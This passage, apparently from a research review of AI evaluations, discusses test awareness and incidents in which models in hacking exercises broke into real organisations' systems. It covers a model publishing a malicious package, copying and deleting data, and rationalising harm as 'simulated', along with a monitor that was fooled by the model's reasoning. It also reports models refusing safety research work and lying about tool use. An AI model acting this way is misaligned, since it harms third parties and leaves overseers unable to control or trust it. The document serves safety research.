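Real system prompts and code did not help with every scenario. Kissane and colleagues also tested an older model, Sonnet 4, on a scenario in which it received alerts about its coming shutdown and had a chance to prevent it. They compared these audits with 30 real transcripts, some of which involved harmful requests or users in unusual situations. Even with the library, the win rate was near zero. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the library to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. An agent seldom gets a chance to stop its own shutdown, so the events made the scenario recognizable as a test even when the files were authentic.

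In their April 2026 report, Souly and colleagues distinguish between test awareness caused by the *task* and test awareness caused by the *environment*. Task clues come from what someone asks the agent to do and what is at stake. Environment clues come from how the tools respond, how the user writes and what the files contain.

To isolate the effect of the environment, they collected real Claude Code sessions from the institute's own staff and had a model summarise the task in each. They then ran those everyday tasks in their simulated environment, which imitated Claude Code's tools and way of handling long conversations. Because the tasks were the same, a model could only tell the simulated sessions from the real ones by differences in the environment. When shown one of each, the pre-release Opus 4.5 picked the simulated session 62% of the time, and most of the other models did worse than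 chance. Their environment also improved on standard Petri, whose transcripts Sonnet 4.5 considered more test-like in 74% of comparisons.

They then used the same environment for their main scenarios, in which the agent could secretly sabotage AI safety research. All the models they tested could now tell the transcripts from real ones, often because the situation was sensitive and the stakes were high. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked.

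A tester can remove environment clues by building better tools, but it may be impossible to remove task clues without changing what the test is about. Souly and colleagues argue that task clues can be acceptable, because an agent may also suspect a test when a real employee asks it to do something strange and important. As long as the tasks are the same in testing and in real use, the agent's suspicion will be similar, and the test will still show how it acts when it is suspicious. A false web address is different, because an agent will never encounter that clue in real use.

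The argument depends on the real tasks existing, but many of the worst risks involve work that companies do not yet give to AI agents. Evidence that suspicion carries over to real use is also limited. Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 harmful requests that people had sent to a chatbot. Both models mentioned a test in about 1% of their responses, so real requests do cause such remarks, but much less often than the institute's scenarios did. The judge in their main experiment was more suspicious. When it compared harmful real conversations with ordinary coding sessions, it tended to pick the harmful conversations as the tests. Gemini 3 Pro showed this tendency less strongly, so models differ in which kinds of task they find suspicious.

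A test that agents recognise can still show something about real use. The institute found no sabotage, but in its scenarios Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, such as work to reduce another model's tendency to preserve itself. Sonnet 4.5 then refused twice in the researchers' real work. One request was only for help formatting text that included descriptions of the scenarios. Two anecdotes are not enough to estimate a rate, but they show that the refusals were not just a reaction to an artificial setting.

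### Whether awareness changes behaviour

One way to find out whether awareness of being tested affects an agent's behaviour is to run the same test with and without a note saying that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), reports this comparison for a programming task that tempts the agent to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the note and in 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. Peralice calls the result very tentative, because it covers a single task and took only a couple of days' work. The note also said that the benchmark measured the agent's behaviour, so it may have worked partly as a hint about what the tester wanted.

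*Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how a model's own values bias its answers, found a similar effect. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias. The paper takes this as evidence that the models had not already silently recognised the test, because if they had, the note would have given them no new information.

By the same reasoning, a note that has no effect is hard to interpret. Knowing about the test may not have changed Fable 5.1's behaviour, or the model may have known already, so the note added nothing. Testers could distinguish these possibilities by also making the test more realistic. If the agent behaves the same in a version it can't recognise as a test, its behaviour probably doesn't depend on awareness. The coding audits were a step in this direction, but their win rate of 32.8% leaves it unclear whether Sonnet 4.5 could still recognise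 them.

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can weaken the activations associated with tests. When Anthropic did this to Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report on a later model, which also misbehaved moderately more often after one such change. Other changes of this kind, and random ones made for comparison, had much smaller effects. These experiments are better evidence of causation than a correlation would be, and they suggest that ordinary tests made both models look somewhat safer than they were. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK institute that reached the same conclusion about open-weight models, which appeared safer in tests when they mentioned being tested.

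OpenAI has found the opposite effect. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings encountered during a task, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised Codex records. All six models respected warnings *less* often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. The lowest real rate is far above the 0.018% for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chats, but that figure counted only mentions of alignment tests, and the Codex cases all involved a warning.

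The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. They respected the warning in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly guessed that the test measured whether they would do so, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it measured their resistance to hostile instructions planted in the material. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. Psychologists would call this an effect of demand characteristics. But the guesses were not assigned at random, and some warnings may have looked more like an attack, which would have affected both the guess and the behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match the test cases to real ones only approximately.

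*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B. The model complied more often, by 24 to 46 percentage points, when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. Counting both kinds of remark as "awareness" would hide this difference, because they predict opposite behaviour.

The same problem affects a figure that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the model's audits, its internal activations linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for not saying which way the choices changed, or by how much. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether the audits make Mythos 5.2 look safer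 than it is, less safe, or neither.

Awareness of being tested changes behaviour in some models and tests, but the direction of the change depends on what the model believes the tester wants, so no single correction can turn a test score into a forecast of real behaviour. Testers can run each scenario with several stated purposes and report how much the results vary. If the results hardly vary and the agent acts the same in a more realistic version of the scenario, it matters less whether the agent recognised the test.

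Testers also need to repeat these checks for each new model. The note that barely affected Fable 5.1 cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify. Its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra.

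## When a test reaches real systems

During security tests in 2026, several Claude models broke into real organisations' computers, which they treated as part of an exercise. Researchers who study evaluation awareness mostly examine whether a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. In these cases, the models recognised that they were in a test but overlooked or dismissed signs that their actions were affecting people outside it.

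### Four exercises with an open internet connection

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, a standard way to measure how well a model can hack. The tester invents a scenario, hides secret information (the flag) on a computer, and tells the model to break in and find it. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, because the aim was to measure what they could do.

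Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises for Anthropic. In its prompts, Anthropic told each model it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth in September.

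| Model | Problem in the exercise | What the model did outside it | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Entered another organisation's system and read one person's private information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The invented company had almost the same name as a real one | Entered the real company's systems, copied user data and deleted records | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
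| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Attacked other organisations' systems and gained access to one | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document mentioned a software package that nobody had published | Published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | It ran out of time |

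Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and neither company noticed the open connection at the time. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January and became known in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

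OpenAI (2026) reported a very similar failure in exercises that Irregular ran with its models. An invented target shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into the site. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore describes the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, not four independent model failures. However, an open connection doesn't explain what the models did once they were using it. Because the incidents share a vendor, they are also poor evidence of how often other tests leak. An initial scan by the independent evaluator METR (2026), for example, found no sign that agents had hacked third parties in its own tests.

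The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem in July because it had deliberately left internet access open. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, nine of them with Mythos 5. The institute found no resulting harm.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the set-up. It wrote that the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developer intends. It added that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour in how far it went to publish its package.

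This explanation is somewhat plausible, because testers build cyber exercises to look real. A good exercise would contain a convincing company website, so finding one does not prove that the agent has left the exercise. More realistic simulations make accidental exits harder to notice.

Anthropic's false statement also gave the models a reason to doubt what they saw, but only up to a point. Suppose the statement convinces a careful reader that there is a 1% chance the connection is live, and each clue the reader then finds is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The chance rises to about 9% after one clue, 50% after two and 91% after three. This assumes the clues are independent, but one elaborate replica could produce many of them. Still, Mythos 5 had good reason to investigate. Its plan came to include searching for money to pay for a phone number, which is unusual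 in such an exercise, yet it never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real.

By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in a biased way so that they could continue, and had been reckless about causing harm. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

Anthropic got some of the new evidence by showing each tool reply from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asking whether it came from a real system. The copies judged that 79% of the replies likely did. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the replies to be real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In 72% of its actions it attributed the replies to the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether they were real.

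This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The separate copies were asked directly, and models usually show more recognition when asked than they do unprompted. The copies also had not seen the statement that there was no internet access, so they had less reason to think of a simulation.

A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the July explanation. Anthropic edited the run's output to make the internet look more clearly real, then replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the sandbox in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. If a mistaken belief had caused the behaviour, weakening that belief should have made the behaviour less frequent.

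When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the computer at the other end was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The model therefore avoided a target it knew was real, though a strong suspicion had not stopped it.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the plan, it acknowledged this in about 88% of answers. Within 200 actions, the figure fell to about 15%, even though the model had seen more of the real internet by then. The model also admitted possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13%), though Anthropic considers this difference small. Anthropic found no evidence that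 the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and only weak hints of unstated doubts when it used tools to interpret the model's activations.

The new analysis also weakened an encouraging conclusion from July, when Anthropic noted that the internal research model, the most recent of the three it then knew about, stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about a 50% chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were closely related, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

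Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models, although it has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study. METR agreed in September to investigate the incidents independently. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that six METR employees had access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that METR could publish without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions. METR does not appear to have published its findings on these incidents by early December 2026. Its November report on Anthropic covered the pace of AI research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

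### Reality and permission in the Opus 4.7 replays

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake from Mythos 5. It wrote that it had found a real website with real users, but assumed the site was part of the exercise because the site was reachable and the name matched. When Anthropic asked it at various points whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it did not.

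Anthropic tested which kind of information would have made a difference by replaying parts of the run with one addition at a time:

| Addition to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Total acting against the real target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
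| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| An explicit prohibition in a message from the operator | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. Anthropic had expected this, because the model had already said the company was real. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If so, the difference between the first two rows has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The drop after the notice is far too large to be due to chance.

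For Opus 4.7, the important question was whether it had permission. One clear sentence about permission stopped the model, but a tester who had tried only to make the real site look more real would have concluded that nothing could.

Despite the 0%, a single prohibition at the start of a long run may not be enough. In a similar experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in transcripts from the internal model and from Opus 4.7, whose run included more than 2,000 actions.

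Replays of the AISI incident also suggest that information that real people are involved has more effect before an attack than during one. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began its attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when researchers had edited its notes to warn that it could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when it had explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

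### Repeating the failure in a simulation

A replay starts a model partway through a run that it, or another model, has already steered towards harm. To see what models would do from the beginning, Anthropic simulated the situation. An auditor model invented a realistic internet and set a capture-the-flag task that could be solved only by going outside the stated limits. Anthropic then counted the runs in which the tested model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system.

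Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Mythos 5's rate is much higher than the others, but the ranking among the rest is less reliable. Opus 4.7 scored only 22%, although it had attacked a real company in four separate runs. In another set of scenarios, models could finish their work only by probing or crossing a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross in 59% of those runs, Mythos 5.1 in none, and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%.

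These percentages also don't predict how often agents will behave badly in real use. The auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the percentages, and nobody knows how often an agent in real use will face an impossible task with unclear limits.

Another difficulty is that the models that caused harm wrote, correctly, that they were in a simulation. In 76% of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people it met as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only when they had written that the environment was a simulation.

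This has two possible explanations. The model may have noticed a flaw, such as a message from a supposed human that reads as if a language model wrote it, and correctly concluded that nobody could get hurt. On the real internet it would find no such flaw and might behave well. Or the model may use the idea of a simulation whenever it needs an excuse to continue, in which case it would do the same on the real internet, as Mythos 5 did. It would write much the same thing in a simulated test either way, so Mythos 5.1's rate in a real version of the exercise could be near zero or as high as the 33% in the simulation.

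A model's stated reasons can help separate the two. In the real incident, Mythos 5 took the systems' date, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment. It also distrusted genuine security certificates because it did not recognise the authorities that issued them. A model can find reasons like these just as easily on the real internet, so one that relies on them in a simulation will probably make the same mistake outside it. A reason that points to a specific flaw in the simulation is less worrying.

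Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took a similar approach for AISI, using simulated versions of the institute's own incident. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of a fault, even when the model wrote that nothing was real. That seems right for deciding whether a fault exists, but such evidence does not show how common the fault will be after release.

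It is risky for a model to reason that an action is acceptable because its environment is simulated, even when it is right about the environment, because it can't always tell. Training may encourage this reasoning, since many training environments are simulations. Anthropic found that about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes contained reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused by reasoning that the website or application was fake. In one, the model bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Anthropic could not identify a single cause of the bias, but a version of Mythos 5 trained on more tasks that reward accepting failure and respecting limits showed less of it.

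Simulations can still give useful negative results if the tester shows that they can detect the fault. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, and none of its production models attacked in it. That result alone could have meant that the simulation was unconvincing or too hard. But Anthropic also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating. This version attacked in 38% of runs, so the test could at least detect a model with a strong tendency to behave this way.

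Newer models do better on such tests, but it is just as unclear what the improvement means. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.1 had never tried to cross the boundary in Anthropic's earlier scenarios, so even a score of zero on one test may not hold on another. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, which makes it harder to predict its behavior in real use from its low rate.

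### Keeping the test contained

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that before the incidents the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers who use its models with reduced cyber safeguards to run them in a sandbox that connects only to the model, and to verify that isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model search for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.

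A tester has to check whether any machine the agent might come to control can reach the internet, not just the agent's own. The internal research model reached the internet through the computers it was supposed to attack.

The prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed, and Anthropic recommends phrasing limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false and would give the agent a reason to interpret real systems as fake. Telling an agent that everything around it is simulated has the same effect, and also implies that nobody can get hurt.

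An explicit rule changes what the test measures. If a tester wants to know whether an agent will respect a stranger's property without a reminder, a prohibition may hide the answer, as it would have for Opus 4.7. The tester can leave the rule out in a fully simulated environment, where a mistake harms nobody, and include it whenever the agent works with real software and networks. The rule also needs repeating during a long run, because the reminders to Mythos 5 quickly lost their effect.

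Testers also need to check the names they use in an exercise. In two sets of exercises, one with Claude and one with an OpenAI model, an invented company shared its name with a real one. A web address that obviously belongs to a test would avoid this, but would also reveal the test. A tester can instead register a plausible address for the invented company, so that any traffic that escapes reaches a computer the tester owns. Choosing an unused name is not enough, because in the Mythos 5 incident the agent created the missing package on a public service. The tester should therefore control every outside name that the exercise mentions.

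The task must have a solution within the limits, and the agent must have a way to give up. Agents that can't finish a task tend to look for another route. Opus 4.6 tried to abort as soon as it had broken its target, then tried seven more times, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept it from stopping. The internal research model lost its target because the machine was set to run for only 24 hours, and some runs lasted longer. Anthropic replayed that run and told the model that it could end an impossible task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding that the target was gone. When the replays started from a later point, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, only 40% ended within ten turns. The instructions should therefore include the offer to stop from the start.

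AISI found a related fault in its own exercise. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without leaving the intended scope. Agents also exceeded that scope in runs where they had all the information they needed, so making a task solvable reduces the danger but does not remove it.

Finally, a person or an automated monitor has to watch the run as it happens and be able to end it. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began, and staff contained the incident within about an hour. Monitoring designed for the test could have caught it sooner. Anthropic has since built a monitor that responds to an escape attempt by blocking the agent's command before it runs, ending the task and alerting a person.

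Such a monitor should not rely on the agent's account of the situation. Anthropic tested a monitor designed to review transcripts afterwards on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But reasoning can also reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, so a tester could run two monitors, one with the reasoning and one without, and stop the run if either raises an alarm.

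These precautions are easiest to apply when the environment is sealed, but some realistic tests need the internet. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and is building controls that allow only particular connections. A list of approved download sites would preserve much of the realism at lower risk, though an agent could still do harm on an approved site if it can post there.

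## Checking the simulation against behaviour after release

A developer can check a simulation by recording its predictions about a model's behaviour before release and measuring that behaviour afterwards. Williams and colleagues designed OpenAI's deployment simulation for this kind of check. It replays past conversations using an unreleased model.

### Five steps from old conversations to a checked forecast

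1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and discard the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply to each prefix in an environment that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
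4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the instructions that a grading model will use for each, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The prefix stays fixed, so the old and new models can answer the same messages. Random sampling also weights each situation by how often it occurred in real use, as Brunswik's representative design requires.

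Regenerating a single reply leaves out what would have followed. If the new model refuses a request, for example, a real user might rephrase it or give up. The earlier replies in the prefix also come from the old model, so the new one continues a conversation it might have handled differently from the start. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but that may not hold for agents, whose runs can last hundreds of steps.

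The fifth step can't reveal the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all lies, the forecast and the later measurement will both be half the true rate, so they will still agree.

### Forecasts for three releases

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This allowed three forecasts, each from one release to the next. The researchers tracked 11 kinds of unsafe content, such as harassment, and nine other behaviours, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. They used only conversations from users who allow their chats to be used this way. They left out business customers, coding agents and chats with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chat better than agent work.

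The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made its final forecasts without having seen the results, but not entirely before the release.

OpenAI already had a test made of difficult prompts, real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the content categories, so the researchers could compare the two methods on 27 changes from one release to the next. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the five cases that only the simulation got right concern extremism, where the difficult prompts had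 produced no unsafe answers from any model and so predicted no change. The simulation's extremism rates were only one or two per 100,000 replies, so its correct predictions there probably rest on very few replies.

In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly eight times and the difficult prompts did so nine times, hardly better than guessing. A developer can't know before release how large the actual change will be, so it is more useful to sort the forecasts by the size of the predicted change. Based on the published rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them.

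The forecast rates were often close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, which means that a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 15 or 7. But the quality varied greatly between categories, as these examples for GPT-5.4 show:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
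|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it missed a rise of similar size in replies that encourage emotional reliance. This may be because one regenerated reply reveals little about a relationship that develops over many messages, but the study does not isolate that cause.

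### No overall gain over assuming that nothing changes

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat a very simple alternative, which takes each rate from the previous release as the forecast for the next. For GPT-5.4 it did not. If the forecast rate is *p* and graders flag *K* of *N* real replies, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score means the real count was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and a test found no evidence of an overall improvement (p = 0.66).

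Common behaviours have the most influence on this average. The excellent forecast for lying about tools almost exactly offset the poor one for fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. The researchers also found that they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting the rate changed the simulation's result from slightly better than the simple alternative to slightly worse, though neither difference was statistically significant.

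The previous release's rates predict the new ones well when little changes, and GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 in many categories. Where a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the real rate better than the previous release's rate did in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of 9 elsewhere. A developer deciding whether to release a model mostly wants to know about large increases, and cannot predict them by assuming that rates will stay the same. But the simulation should not automatically replace the old rates, which may be the better estimate for behaviours where the two models act alike.

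The simulation also predicted GPT-5.4's rates better than the difficult prompts did in six of nine categories. The statistical test favoured the simulation (p = 0.047), but the team does not count this as confirmation because it had corrected an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

### The 21-fold error and its causes

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and was the only new kind of misalignment that the team knew of in ChatGPT across these releases. When the researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, they found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have learned of it before that release. But the simulation underestimated its frequency in GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2.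 Estimating how often a behaviour occurs depends much more on the details of the environment than detecting it does.

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the researchers collected them. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's *own* conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. They could then compare three rates:

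- *A*, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 answering prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations
- *B*, from GPT-5.4 answering prefixes from its own conversations in the replay environment
- *C*, the real rate for GPT-5.4

*B* and *C* involve the same model and the same kind of conversation, so the gap between them measures the environment's error. *A* and *B* share a model and an environment, so the gap between them measures the effect of changed conversations. The two errors multiply:

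*A*/*C* = (*A*/*B*) × (*B*/*C*)

The two errors can also partly cancel. Suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000, the replay of the model's own conversations gives 10, and the forecast is 15. The environment has halved the rate and the older conversations have then raised it by half, so the forecast is only a quarter too low. A tester who compared only the forecast with the real rate would think the environment was more accurate than it is.

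The simulated environment was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in the conversations can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, so the environment accounts for a factor of at least eight.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that the replays generated replies through different software from the real product. They have since fixed this. Calculator hacking consists entirely of an odd use of one tool, so even a small difference in how the replay handled the browser could plausibly have suppressed it. The study does not trace the exact fault.

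This is fairly good news for OpenAI, since engineers can fix an environment but can't control how people will use a new model. However, the four models were similar products. A release that gives users a major new ability could change their conversations much more, and the researchers warn against assuming the method would still work then.

Rates also change without a new model. The typical week-to-week variation within one release was often larger than the change between releases. Some of this variation may come from updates to the system prompt. The researchers had sampled prefixes from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent conversations might have produced better forecasts.

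Preparing real conversations for replay can also introduce errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety testing, forecast an increase in fabricated facts but warned that it might not be real. OpenAI removes identifying details from conversations before replaying them, and it believes this can cause the grader to report fabrication where there was none.

By July, the repaired environment was more accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations produced a median error of 1.2-fold for unsafe content and 1.5-fold for other misbehaviour. OpenAI also began comparing simulations of the new and old models, which requires only relative validity because an error common to both would cancel out.

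The same improvements made the old estimates and the new measurements no longer comparable, so OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. Rerunning the old graders and settings after the release would avoid this. The GPT-5.6 simulation found no calculator hacking, which is encouraging, but the earlier simulation had missed about 95% of it, so the reliability of this finding depends on how well the repairs worked.

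### Public conversations for outside testers

Researchers outside OpenAI can't see its users' conversations. The closest public substitute is WildChat, a collection of 1 million conversations from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

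Predictions based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for those based on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but would be a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. If an outside tester measures 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. That is precise enough to distinguish very common problems from very rare ones. Using WildChat, they also found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations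 predate the behaviour.

The predictions were worse for six categories connected with agent work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have completed a task. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme errors probably inflate this figure, because the average error across all the misalignment categories was only 3.6-fold. But WildChat does badly here because its conversations can't show what an agent does after an hour of work with a terminal. About two-thirds of those sampled contain no more than two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting.

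Outside testers usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid that reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, since a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Outsiders can use WildChat to test models from different companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of these conversations with 15 models from four companies, then compared the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, which generates audit scenarios. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order.

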